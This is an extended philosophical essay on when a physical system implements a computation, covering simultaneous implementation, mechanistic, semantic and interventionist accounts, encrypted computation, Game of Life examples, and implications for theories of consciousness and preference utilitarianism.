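Causal conditions apply only after someone has sorted a system's physical states into groups, and a well-made device can meet them under more than one sorting. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes a gate with two inputs and three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). The gate emits a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. If we count high as 1 and both medium and low as 0, the gate emits 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If we instead count low as 0 and both medium and high as 1, it emits 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

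Unlike Putnam's labelling of the rock, each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together and covers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Shagrir calls the phenomenon simultaneous implementation.

The same thing can happen to a whole machine. Shagrir mentions a second gate, which emits a high voltage when exactly one input is high, a low voltage when both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. It computes XOR if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium counts as 1 too. Suppose the two-bit machine's chip uses this gate to work out the new y, and receives a high voltage for an input of 1 and a low voltage for an input of 0. The run from (0,0) with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 then goes like this:

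| Time | Voltages in the two cells | Only high is 1 | Medium and high are 1 | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low, low | (0,0) | (0,0) | high |
| 1 | low, high | (0,1) | (0,1) | low |
| 2 | high, low | (1,0) | (1,0) | high |
| 3 | low, medium | (0,0) | (0,1) | high |
| 4 | medium, high | (0,1) | (1,1) | none |

Counting only high as 1 gives the familiar run of the two-bit machine, while counting medium as 1 too gives a run of another machine, whose rules are x' = y and y' = x OR u. The chip follows all eight rules of each machine, and x and y have their own cells under both labellings, so it meets Chalmers's conditions for both. Chalmers could accept this, since he allows one system to run several computations. But anyone who thinks the chip is running only one of the two machines needs a further reason for choosing that one.

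*Computation in Context* uses the term "labelling scheme" for a grouping of physical states plus a choice of value for each group. Two schemes can share a grouping and differ only in the values. For example, a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and OR if 5 volts means 0. Some early electronic computers used the second convention. Swapping every 0 and 1 translates the AND description into the OR description. No such swap turns XOR into OR, because XOR gives 1 for two of its four input pairs and OR gives 1 for three. The XOR and OR readings of the three-level chip therefore differ in which physical states they group together, and that is harder to dismiss as a difference in names.

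### What the system is for

An engineer would probably settle the question by asking what the chip is for. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also appeals to purpose in his mechanistic account. He holds that only a functional mechanism can compute, meaning an organized set of components that have jobs to do, like the parts of an engine or a digestive system. Such a mechanism computes if its job is to process vehicles, such as voltages or marks on paper, according to a certain kind of rule. The rule must depend on differences between parts of the vehicles and must not specify what the vehicles are made of.

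Piccinini's account excludes a rock, because a rock has no components with jobs. It also excludes a stomach, whose components do have jobs, because the stomach's job depends on the chemistry of food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the account's ability to make sense of mistakes as an advantage. Suppose a fault makes the chip's gate produce 1 when x and u are both 1. On a purely causal account, the chip has correctly run some other machine, but on Piccinini's account it has miscomputed, because the gate's job was not to produce 1 for those inputs.

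Piccinini's account faces a difficulty because, as Shagrir notes, it makes a laptop's function depend on what the laptop contributes to the goals of its designers or users. If two factories make identical three-level chips, one for customers who need XOR and the other for customers who need OR, the chips run different machines even though their voltages are all the same. Piccinini could reply that both chips have the function of following the full three-level rule, and that XOR and OR are just two summaries of it. That removes the conflict, but it also means that neither factory's customers are right about which machine their chip is running.

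### What the states mean

Shagrir doubts that function is the extra condition needed and proposes meaning instead. On his semantic view, a computing system implements some formal structure, some of its physical quantities represent things in a target domain, and its input-output function preserves relations between those things. Suppose the inputs of the AND/OR gate represent smoke in two rooms, with medium voltage for a faint trace and high voltage for dense smoke. If the output represents dense smoke in both rooms, only high voltage counts as 1 and the gate computes AND. If it represents smoke of any density in either room, medium voltage also counts as 1 and the gate computes OR. On this view, rocks and hurricanes don't compute because they don't represent anything, though Shagrir accepts that any physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances.

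Some critics object that a calculator would still run the same computation if its digits stood for apples and oranges instead of zero and one. Shagrir agrees, and replies that meaning matters only when it changes how physical states are sorted, as it does with the smoke detectors. Others object that the gate responds to voltages, not to what they mean. Shagrir accepts this too, but distinguishes what a process responds to from how we should classify it.

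The charge of circularity is more serious. If computation depends on meaning, computation alone cannot explain meaning. Shagrir answers that a computational theory of mind can still succeed if it also explains the meanings in non-mental terms. This is consistent, but it leaves the hardest part to another theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that computability theory does not seem to presuppose representation. It also notes that painting a picture manipulates representations without being a computation, so the semantic view has to specify which manipulations count.

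One can also doubt that meaning determines how the voltages are grouped in the example. If a siren is wired to the gate and sounds only at a high voltage, the wiring already groups low and medium voltages together. Piccinini and others have challenged Shagrir's argument and try to classify computations without mentioning content.

### What the model describes

Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* defends descriptivism, the view that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model describes it accurately. As in Chalmers's account, the system must follow the model's transition rules in counterfactual circumstances too. It must also be able to enter the very states the model specifies.

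Rescorla argues that the states in a computational model need not be defined only by their place in a causal structure. He imagines an architect who orders an elevator that implements a model with four buttons and four states. Each state specifies whether the door is open or closed and whether the elevator is on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box that never moves. It has a door, four buttons and a red light that turns on or off exactly when the elevator should have changed floors. When the architect complains, the engineer replies that the box has the right causal structure. Rescorla sides with the architect, because the model specifies when the elevator is on the second floor and the box never gets there.

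A data sheet that defined 1 as "above 6.5 volts" would similarly rule out the OR reading of the three-level chip. But which readings are allowed then depends on the practice that gives the model its content. Rescorla argues that this is harmless, because a recipe also gets its meaning from a practice, and whether a cook added salt is still objective. He does not try to define implementation in simpler terms, and he grants that practice sometimes leaves a model ambiguous. A "memory location", for example, may be a fixed place in the hardware or an address whose contents move around, and a designer can stipulate which. The two-bit machine is also ambiguous, because its definition mentions only 0 and 1. Unless somebody stipulates more, both readings of the chip are accurate.

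### Who encodes and decodes

A stipulation of this kind is part of the definition of computing for Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?* They start with someone who has an abstract problem, such as adding the binary numbers 01 and 10. The user encodes the problem by setting voltages in two registers, lets the hardware change by the laws of physics, and decodes the final voltages as 11. If E is the encoding, H the physical change, D the decoding and C the abstract operation of addition, the device works when

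D(H(E(m))) = C(m)

for the problems m that the user wants to solve. Horsman and colleagues draw this as a square with abstract objects along the top and physical ones along the bottom. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same corner, or near enough for the purpose at hand.

Physicists use the same kind of diagram to test a theory, working out the abstract route, carrying out the physical one and comparing the results. Once they trust the theory, they can follow one route and infer the result of the other. An engineer calculates how a bridge will behave before building it, while a computer user runs a physical system to learn the result of an abstract process. Horsman and colleagues therefore define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. It requires a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode and decode, at least one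 basic physical operation, and diagrams that commute.

The rock fails because its observer had to know the machine's states before labelling the temperatures, and so learned nothing from the rock. The three-level chip passes with either grouping. Horsman and colleagues note that different decodings can produce different computations when everything else stays the same. Two users could therefore run different machines on the same chip.

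This definition is sensible for a computer as a tool but fits less well with systems that nobody is using. If the last user dies while the chip is running, the chip's cells keep changing as before, but nobody is predicting anything. Horsman and colleagues say the "computational entity" that encodes and decodes need not be a conscious human. A theory that explains a mind by the brain's computations would then have to find such an entity for the brain and explain its role without assuming a mind that reads the results.

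### Accepting every mapping

Unlike most of these proposals, *Computation in Context* places no general limit on mappings. It concedes that every sufficiently complex system implements every computational model, but only relative to some labelling scheme. It compares this to an example from Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count decks. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we have decided what to count, the answer is no longer up to us.

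If every labelling of a robot's physical states is allowed, the robot implements every path-finding algorithm and we cannot predict where it will go. Once we fix one labelling, we can make a definite prediction, which may turn out to be false. Researchers also have reasons for grouping and labelling states as they do. Manufacturers design ordinary circuits to have two stable voltage levels, so it makes sense to group voltages around those levels. A neuroscientist's labels might refer to neurons and their firing rates, so they would not apply to rocks, which have neither.

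This explains why triviality arguments have never troubled working engineers. It is less helpful for counting instances of a computation, because there is no count until someone chooses a scheme, and *Computation in Context* leaves open whether any scheme is privileged in a deeper sense. The paper also accepts that scientists who use different schemes may sometimes talk past each other.

Schweizer, in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019), also keeps the simple mapping account without restrictions, and uses it to reject the thesis that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. That thesis is what made implementation so important to philosophers of mind. If a rock implements the same automaton as a person and has no thoughts, then having thoughts takes more than implementing the automaton. Psychologists can still use computation to explain human abilities, because humans,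 unlike rocks, have such abilities to explain. On this view, the rock's mapping is legitimate but useless.

Searle argued that the physics of a computer includes voltages but no 0s and 1s. In his view, voltages are symbols only when someone treats them as symbols, much as an object is a chair only relative to people who use it as one. This position is often confused with the claim that his wall runs WordStar. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation, with causal and counterfactual conditions, might exclude the wall, but he thought the symbols would still depend on an interpreter. If he is right, a brain computes only in the sense that someone could interpret it that way, and the interpretation cannot explain how the brain produces a mind.

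The three-level chip shows that this is partly right, since a complete account of its voltages fits XOR and OR equally well. But that account rules out many other machines, and no observer can make the chip compute AND by deciding to read medium as 1. Searle's stronger conclusion follows only if an observer must always choose between the remaining candidates. Several philosophers have looked for properties of the mapping, or of the system, that could determine the choice instead.

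### Short mappings

Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that the mappings in triviality arguments are made after the fact, whereas a proper mapping has to be chosen beforehand and stay the same while the system runs. Godfrey-Smith adds that the physical states in one group should resemble each other. These requirements rule out many of Putnam's groups, but the three-level chip meets them on both readings.

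Tyler Millhouse (2019) proposes a measure of how contrived a mapping is. Roughly, he prefers the interpretation that needs the shortest program to turn a physical description of the system into a computational one. For a normal chip, the program is a single rule, "write 1 if the voltage is above the threshold", however long the chip runs. For a rock matched to an irregular series of states, the program needs a separate entry for every moment, so it grows with the length of the run.

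A short rule for mapping physical states to computational ones is not enough to make a system count as computing. Suppose a rock in the sun warms one degree at a time from T to T+3, and we want to treat it as a device that alternates between 0 and 1. The rule "write 0 for even steps and 1 for odd ones" is very short. But Millhouse also requires the mapping to hold in counterfactual circumstances, and the rock fails this requirement because it would not warm up in the evening.

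The clerk who records every input in a notebook is a harder case. The program "run the two-bit machine on this list and report the final state" is short and correct for every possible list, but the program itself does the whole computation. Millhouse can answer that his criterion compares rival interpretations, and that the notebook is more simply interpreted as a plain list. But one reading of the three-level chip puts the threshold at 6.5 volts and the other at 3.5, so neither program is noticeably shorter. Program length also depends somewhat on the programming language, which hardly matters for a large machine but could easily determine which interpretation of a two-bit machine has the shorter program.

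### States that reveal too much

Anderson and Piccinini (2024) propose the robust mapping account, which has three conditions according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation. Its physical transitions must map to the corresponding computational transitions. Every physical state in a group must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

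The last condition is new, and it excludes the warming rock in a different way. If we know only that the alternating device is in state 0, we can infer that 1 comes next, but not whether this is the first 0 or the second. We can infer which 0 it is from the rock's temperature, so the temperature carries more information than the state it is supposed to implement. The clerk's notebook fails for the same reason, because it contains the entire history of inputs, while (x,y) holds only two bits. The condition improves on Chalmers's account, which had no settled way to exclude such input memories when the automaton's states have no parts.

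Applied strictly, the condition also rejects both readings of the three-level chip. One reading counts only a high voltage as 1. The machine's rules allow y to be 0 after x and u were both 0 or both 1, but the cell holds a low voltage only if both were low, so we can infer from a low voltage that both were 0. The other reading also counts a medium voltage as 1, but we can infer different things about the previous tick from a medium voltage than from a high one. Rejecting both readings may be right, since the chip keeps a distinction that the two-bit machine lacks.

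Ordinary computers also fail the condition if every physical trace of the past counts, because real memory cells keep slight traces, such as a small difference in voltage or temperature after a switch. Applying the condition therefore requires deciding which physical differences to ignore, or how much extra information to tolerate.

### How much work the mapping does

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the work a physical system does with the work needed to map its states to those of a computation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move from the waterfall, we would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. If we can construct the reduction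 only by first working out a good move, the waterfall contributes nothing to choosing the move.

This suggests a test that compares the best chess program that can consult the waterfall with the best one that cannot. If consulting the waterfall never saves time or memory, there is no reason to say that it plays chess. A laptop passes the test because typing in a position and reading a move off the screen takes far less work than choosing the move.

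The rock fails Aaronson's test because we have to run the two-bit machine ourselves to know which label each interval should get. The clerk's notebook also fails, because using its mapping means going through the whole list and applying the machine's rules at every entry. The notebook's mapping is short, so a simple measure of length would not clearly rule it out.

This test needs problems that can grow. Reading a voltage and comparing it with a threshold takes at least as much work as computing a single XOR, so for a machine as small as ours, even the chip saves us almost nothing. Chess on an ordinary board has a fixed, finite number of positions, so a precise version of the argument has to consider boards of any size. The test also can't be used to determine whether the three-level chip computes XOR or OR, because both are equally easy to read off it. And it measures how useful a system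 is to someone who wants its results, but a process could in principle be a run of a program without being useful to anybody.

### An encrypted run

Encryption can make a computation hard to read without removing it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. A version for the two-bit machine is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose Alice hides each bit by XORing it with a secret bit, called a mask. XORing the result with the same mask recovers the original bit. She masks the starting state and the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, and sends only the masked bits to an ordinary chip, which follows the usual rules.

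Those rules involve nothing except copying and XOR, so Alice can keep track of the masks. The mask on the new x is the old mask on y, and the mask on the new y is the old mask on x XOR the mask on the input. If the starting masks are (1,1) and the input masks are 1, 1, 0, 1, the chip receives 0, 1, 1, 0 and the run looks like this:

| Time | Chip's cells | Masks | State after unmasking |
|---|---|---|---|
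| 0 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| 2 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| 3 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |

The last column is the original run. But the masks follow the two-bit machine's rules, so Alice has to run the machine herself to unmask the chip, and by Aaronson's test the chip gives her no help. A different set of masks would turn the same cells into any other four-step run of the machine. The chip is running the two-bit machine on the masked inputs, but the case for saying it runs the machine on 1, 0, 1, 1 is no stronger than the case for the rock.

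Practical schemes differ in both respects. In 2009 Craig Gentry devised the first fully homomorphic scheme, which can run any program on encrypted data. Decrypting the result takes a fixed amount of work, however long the program ran. In the usual public-key versions, the published key also determines what each piece of encrypted data stands for, although nobody knows how to work this out in a reasonable time without the secret key.

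A server that runs a program in this way passes Aaronson's test for someone with the secret key, because it saves them work. To everyone else it looks like noise. Whether the server is running the program therefore depends on whether an efficient mapping only has to exist or someone must be able to find it. If someone must be able to find it, destroying the last copy of the key in another country would stop the server from running the program, even though nothing in the server had changed. That is hard to accept if being an instance of a computation is a physical fact about the server. It is more plausible that the mapping, which includes the key, only has to exist.

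But the length of keys then needs a limit, because otherwise Putnam's list of labels would count as a very long key. A natural limit, which combines Copeland's requirement with Millhouse's, is that the key must be fixed before the run and must not grow with the run's length. Gentry's keys meet this condition, but Alice's masks and the rock's labels do not, because they need new entries for every step.

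The other accounts differ on whether the encrypted server computes. Horsman and colleagues can count it as computing because a user encodes the problem and decodes the answer. Godfrey-Smith's similarity requirement would exclude the hidden program because, under a good encryption scheme, encrypted 0s look no more like each other than like encrypted 1s.

### Partitions tested by intervention

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) give two conditions that a computational property must meet if consciousness could depend on it. They try to do this without relying on keys, users or purposes.

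- The property must be intrinsic to the system. Its presence must not change when we rename the system's variables, as long as we leave the transitions and the responses to interventions alone. A triangle likewise keeps its angles when we swap the x- and y-axes.
- The property must involve causal organization under intervention. It must rest on a space of possible states whose variables constrain each other, and not on a single path through that space. Changing a variable must also have characteristic effects, which can differ between mechanisms even if their ordinary outputs match.

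An intervention sets a variable to a value and then lets the system run on its own, which is different from renaming the variable. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, responds reliably to interventions on its temperature, but it has only one relevant variable, so it lacks the organization that the second condition requires. In the two-bit machine, by contrast, x and y affect each other.

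Ma and Kanai divide the observer's contribution into labels, partitions and grain. They agree with Searle that labels are arbitrary, and repeat an example from Lerchner (2026) in which the same series of voltages can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock prices. A partition includes the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions we allow. Scientists choose it with the help of theory, but they can get it wrong because a partition, unlike a label, predicts effects that an experiment may fail to find. Grain is the level of detail at which we describe the states. Ma and Kanai hold that the system's own dynamics can determine the grain once the partition is chosen.

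One of the measures they mention is effective information, which is how much we can learn from a system's next state about the state we have just set. We can calculate it for the three-level chip by setting its variables to every combination equally often. The XOR reading then gives 2 bits and the OR reading about 1.81, because OR produces 1 more often than 0 and we therefore learn less about its inputs. The full description with all three voltages gives about 3.04 bits. So the measure ranks XOR above OR without relying on an observer, but it ranks a three-level machine above both.

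Other measures may lead to different choices. Ma and Kanai accept this and say that the choice depends on one's theory of consciousness, which must be supported by evidence from brains. Experiments on the chip would not help, because each of its three descriptions correctly predicts the effect of every intervention at its own level of detail.

They use the same distinction to answer Horsman and colleagues. People can change how they encode a problem without affecting how the device responds to interference, whereas a partition has to match the dependencies that experiments reveal. They leave the wider dispute open and claim only that computation can be understood in ways other than encoding and decoding. They also admit that a system does not determine its own boundary or which interventions count, so the observer-independence they claim holds only given a partition supplied by theory.

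How much this concession matters depends on the system. In an ordinary chip, the obvious intervention is to change the voltages of single cells, which immediately reveals the machine the chip implements. In the encrypted server, flipping stored bits one by one will mostly produce nonsense. Replacing a whole block of encrypted data with a valid encryption of 1 will change the hidden program's later states exactly as its rules require, but only the holder of the secret key can see that it has done so.

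## Telling the parts of a process from stored descriptions and unrelated matter

The accounts of implementation so far all start with a system whose boundary has already been drawn. The Game of Life is convenient for studying how to draw one because its laws are simple. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

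Suppose a large grid contains a pattern that runs the two-bit machine. The pattern has one loop for x and another for y, and a glider circulates in each loop whose bit is 1. Far away is a blueprint of the machine made of blocks, which are two-by-two squares of cells that are on. A block never changes, because each of its cells has three neighbours that are on and no cell outside it touches more than two of its cells. The machine has eight rules, each with a two-bit next state, so the blueprint has 16 sites, eight with a block for a 1 and eight with a gap for a 0. A ninth block, left over from an old collision, lies by itself elsewhere in the grid.

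### Testing each region

We can try to sort the grid's regions with two tests. The effect test is to change the cells in a region, let the grid's rule run, and check whether the machine later goes through different states. The role test is to check whether the region carries one of the machine's variables, so that setting the region to the pattern for 0 or 1 has the consequences the machine's rules give that value.

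The loop for x passes both tests. If the machine is in (1,0) and receives a 1, it goes to (0,0). If we first delete the glider from x's loop, the machine is in (0,0) instead, and the same input takes it to (0,1), as its rules require. If we delete the stray block or a block in the blueprint, the machine runs as before. None of these blocks carries x or y either, so they fail both tests.

The results depend on which changes we allow. If we turn off one cell of a block, it comes back at the next tick because it has three neighbours that are on. If we turn off two, the whole block disappears. A machine could use the presence of a block to store a bit, and an experimenter who flipped cells one at a time would wrongly conclude that the block was not part of the machine. Changes can also be too drastic. If we replaced the stray block, or a patch of empty cells, with a glider aimed at the machine,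 the glider would wreck the run when it arrived. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so a region 1,000 cells away can't affect the machine for 1,000 ticks, but over a long enough run almost any region could pass the effect test.

A sensible limit is to intervene only by removing a region's contents or swapping them for others that the region has in normal operation. Kanai and Ma also allow only interventions that belong to the system's own physical organization, but on a bare grid nobody has identified the system yet. We would have to guess the system's boundary, intervene, and revise the guess if the effects made no sense.

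Another gap is that the blueprint and the stray block get the same results, although only the blueprint describes the machine. Being able to read the machine's rules off the blueprint doesn't fully distinguish it, because blocks can form the same pattern by accident. If each of 16 sites had even odds of holding a block, they would match the blueprint once in every 65,536 attempts on average, so a sufficiently large and messy grid would contain many accidental blueprints. If we could also choose the code freely, any 16 sites would describe the machine, so the code needs the limits that apply to mappings, such as being short and fixed in advance. To exclude the accidents as well, we would have to consider how the blocks came to be there, or whether anything on the grid can read them.

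### Power, clocks and spare memory

On an ordinary chip, the two tests can give different results. Cutting the power ends the run, so the power supply passes the effect test, but the two-bit machine has no variable for power. Kanai and Ma include the power state in the physical state of a digital machine, together with its clocks, registers, memory and buses (the wires that carry data between components). That is reasonable for predicting what the hardware will do, but it does not determine which of these items carry the variables of a particular computation.

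The kind of effect a change has helps identify the parts of a process. Changing the cell for x puts the chip into another of the machine's four states, and the chip then behaves as the machine's rules predict. Cutting the power leaves the chip in a condition that the rules don't cover. A small drop in the supply voltage usually changes nothing.

The clock is harder to classify. If we run it at half speed, the machine goes through the same states in the same order but takes twice as long. Whether this counts as an effect depends on whether the computation includes its timing. The clock also makes both cells update together. Suppose the machine is in (0,1) with an input of 0, and should therefore go to (1,0). If a fault in the clock lets x update first, x becomes 1, and y then becomes 1 XOR 0, which is 1. The chip ends up in (1,1) instead of (1,0). So the chip needs the clock to follow the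 rules, although the clock carries neither x nor y.

The disagreement can go the other way when there is spare memory. Suppose the chip has a third cell, z, that holds a bit nothing reads. Changing it has no effect on x or y, so it is unrelated matter for the two-bit machine. But we could define a three-bit machine by adding the rule z' = z. The same cell now holds one of the machine's variables, even though changing it affects nothing else. Real specifications often include memory like this, since a program may have a thousand locations available and use only ten. Maudlin's argument concerns whether such idle parts could matter to a mind.

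So we can't sort matter into constituents and the rest without first saying which computation we mean.

### Descriptions in use

A stored description can become part of a process without changing. While a disk holding a program sits on a shelf, flipping one of the program's bits affects no computation. Once an operating system has copied the program into memory, flipping the bit on the disk still doesn't affect the run, but flipping the copied bit in memory changes what the processor does when it next fetches that instruction. Flipping the copied bit has no effect if the processor has already fetched the instruction for the last time, or is using another copy in its cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor). The effect test therefore has to specify a time as well as a region.

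In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could build a copy of itself by using one tape in two ways. He later worked out a version on a grid whose cells each have 29 possible states. A part called the constructor reads instructions from the tape and builds whatever they describe. The tape describes only the machine's body, because a tape that also described itself would have to contain a smaller tape, and so on forever. A controller first has the constructor build a new body from the tape. It then has a copier duplicate the tape symbol by symbol, without following the instructions, and puts the duplicate into the new body.

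Suppose we alter one symbol on the tape and the offspring can still reproduce. If we alter it before the constructor reads it, the offspring has an altered body and an altered tape. If we alter it after the body is finished but before the copier reaches it, the offspring has a normal body and an altered tape, and the alteration first appears in the body of its own offspring. If we wait until the copier has finished, this offspring has a normal body and a normal tape.

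While the parent's constructor or copier is reading the tape, the tape is part of the parent's activity, because its symbols help determine the parent's next step. The tape is also a stored description of a machine that doesn't exist yet. It can be both because the parent's activity and the future machine's activity are different processes.

### Which machine an emulator runs

An emulator uses a description throughout its run. Suppose another pattern on the grid is a general-purpose machine with 16 sites for a table and two for x and y. For each tick of the two-bit machine, it takes three steps: it combines x, y and the input into a number from 0 to 7, fetches the two bits stored under that number, and writes them over x and y. If we copy the blueprint into the table, the emulator goes through the usual run.

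The sites for x and y pass both tests, provided that we look at them only when a three-step cycle is complete. The table also passes the effect test, but the effect is different. The table's entry for state (0,1) and input 0 is 10. If we delete the block for the 1, the entry becomes 00 and the run changes:

| Time | Input received | State with original table | State with altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
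| 0 | 1 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| 2 | 1 | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| 3 | 1 | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| 4 | none | (0,1) | (1,1) |

The altered run breaks one of the two-bit machine's rules between times 1 and 2, and the emulator would break it again whenever the same state and input came up. Unlike changing x, which only puts the machine in another state, changing the table turns it into another machine. The run with the original table fetches only three entries, or six bits, so we could alter the other ten sites without affecting it.

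On Chalmers's account, the emulator implements two machines. One is the general-purpose machine, whose variables include the table sites. The other is the two-bit machine, whose only variables are x and y. For the two-bit machine, the table and the interpreter (the part that follows the table) serve the same function as the wiring in a chip. Changing the table would produce a different machine, just as rewiring a chip would, but a chip still computes even though its wiring could have been different.

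Some theories of consciousness imply that an emulator lacks something that the original has. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, bases consciousness on a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that the theory includes a measure of this integration, called Φ, and a rule for dividing up the world before applying the measure. The rule therefore provides a way to find a system's boundaries without referring to programs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts under this rule, none of them with any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it was running. A silicon brain would still count as conscious if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural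 brain.

Graham Findlay and colleagues developed this argument in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay's group argues that a stored-program computer can be functionally equivalent to another system of on-off units that it simulates, without having the same experience under integrated information theory.

Kanai and Ma think that arguments against simulated minds often confuse simulation and implementation with two stronger relations, realization and duplication. A system realizes a computation if it implements the computation and the mapping from physical to computational states groups the physical states by differences that affect how the system itself behaves. It duplicates another system only if it also reproduces that system's physical makeup.

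The emulator on our grid implements the two-bit machine, and there is a good case that it also realizes that machine, since the interpreter reads and overwrites the sites for x and y in every cycle. It does not duplicate the machine with the glider loops, because its cells are arranged differently. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, realization is enough without duplication. They think we have to examine the organization of each stored-program computer to tell whether it realizes what it simulates.

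Kanai and Ma have two replies to integrated information theory. First, they argue that treating the hardware elements as the units of a computer is itself an outsider's choice, since a unit could instead be a combination of elements, such as a weighted mixture of several hardware variables. Their second reply concerns the theory's exclusion postulate, which says that a system is conscious only at the level of detail at which it is most integrated. Without this postulate, an emulator could support an experience at the level of the emulated machine, whatever was true of the hardware. They don't claim to have refuted the postulate, only that the dispute depends on it.

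If the first reply lets arbitrary combinations of hardware variables serve as units, it restores the freedom of grouping that triviality arguments exploit, and the reply then depends on how we limit that freedom. But the defenders of integrated information theory can't settle the matter by experimenting on the emulator either, because both sides make the same predictions about what it will do. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about AI consciousness to which level of description is critical. Their levels run from behaviour and computation to intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weight the levels and read the evidence. They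 present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter.

### Programs that make a physical difference

In all these cases we chose a region and a machine and then asked how they were related. Kosoy and Appel instead try to infer from a hypothesis about the whole universe which programs are running. They begin with a list of programs and consider every way of assigning outputs to them. An agent that hasn't run a program may not know its output, so it has to treat several of these assignments as possible.

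The bridge transform takes a joint hypothesis about program outputs and physical states. It returns a belief about both and about the set of output assignments that the physical facts leave open. A program counts as running if all the assignments in this set agree on its output.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is that a lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The possible combinations are (1, lit) and (0, dark). The transform accepts an open set only if we can swap the actual output for any other in the set and still have a combination that the hypothesis allows. When the lamp is lit, the open set can't be {0, 1}, because swapping 1 for 0 would give (0, lit). It has to be {1}, so the program is running. If we replace the lamp with a rock that is warm whatever the output, both (1, warm) and (0, warm) are possible. The open set can then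 be {0, 1}, so we don't have to conclude that the program is running.

The transform also handles unreliable connections. Suppose the lamp is lit 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is lit at least 20% of the time and dark at least 10% of the time, so the two distributions overlap by 30%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program then has at most a 30% probability of not running.

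However, the transform can show that a program is running, but not that it isn't. For the warm rock, it accepts {1} as well as {0, 1}. Kosoy and Appel think this is unavoidable, because a closer look at any object might reveal small features that depend on further programs. The transform therefore doesn't imply that a rock runs every program, but it doesn't rule this out either.

Because of this one-sidedness, an agent that uses the theory to make decisions must have preferences that follow what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, roughly that running more programs never makes the world worse. A selfish agent of this kind would regard death as the worst possible outcome and would never object to another copy of itself. Humans can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel call the principle the most objectionable feature of their approach.

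The results also depend on what the agent doesn't know. If a hypothesis already contains the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, that fact counts as physically manifest in every state. The theory represents ignorance by sets of probability distributions, because with a single distribution nearly every program would always count as running. Kosoy and Appel accept that this dependence on ignorance makes their facts about computation look subjective. They point out that an agent is a physical object, so the state of the universe reflects what it has learned. They suggest that there may be an objective sense of "running", but they have not worked one out.

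If we apply the transform to our grid, the blocks of the blueprint do not make the program count as running, because they would be in the same places whatever the machine's output was. A row of blocks that some other pattern had laid down to record the output would make it count, because the record depends on the output. The transform therefore distinguishes a program's text from its run but doesn't distinguish the run from a record of its result. It also doesn't identify where the program is running. We could apply the transform only to a chosen region, but a region containing only the record would still count as running the program.

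Kosoy and Appel use the Game of Life to show how an agent could value things that are not basic ingredients of its universe. Their example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. They count a stretch of Life history as real if the universe runs the computations that lead from its earlier cells to its later ones. A cell's state depends on a square of 9 cells one tick earlier and 25 cells two ticks earlier, so the stretch has to include every earlier cell that could have influenced the later ones. The agent would then count the gliders in a laptop's simulation of Life as real, although nothing in the laptop's physics is a Life cell.

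### Scoring every structure

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, also starts from a world of cells, but looks for preferences instead of programs. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, but a list of cells doesn't specify who "everyone" is. Oesterheld therefore includes every structure, meaning any finite set of cells together with their states. A 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, so there are more than 10³⁰ structures to consider at every tick. They include single cells, halves of gliders, and combinations of a machine with a distant block.

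He treats each possible goal, u, as a hypothesis that would explain why a structure, s, exists at time i, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

Here P(s at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximize u would have chosen to put s there. P(u) is higher for simpler goals. If s promotes u much better than most other structures would, u becomes a more probable goal. Entropy, for example, increases almost regardless of which structures are present, so its increase is little evidence that a structure has the goal of increasing it. The welfare of s is then

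U(s at i) = the sum over all u of P(u | s at i) × u(h)

where u(h) is how well the actual history of the world, h, satisfies the goal. Adding this up for all structures at all times gives the total that a preference utilitarian should maximize.

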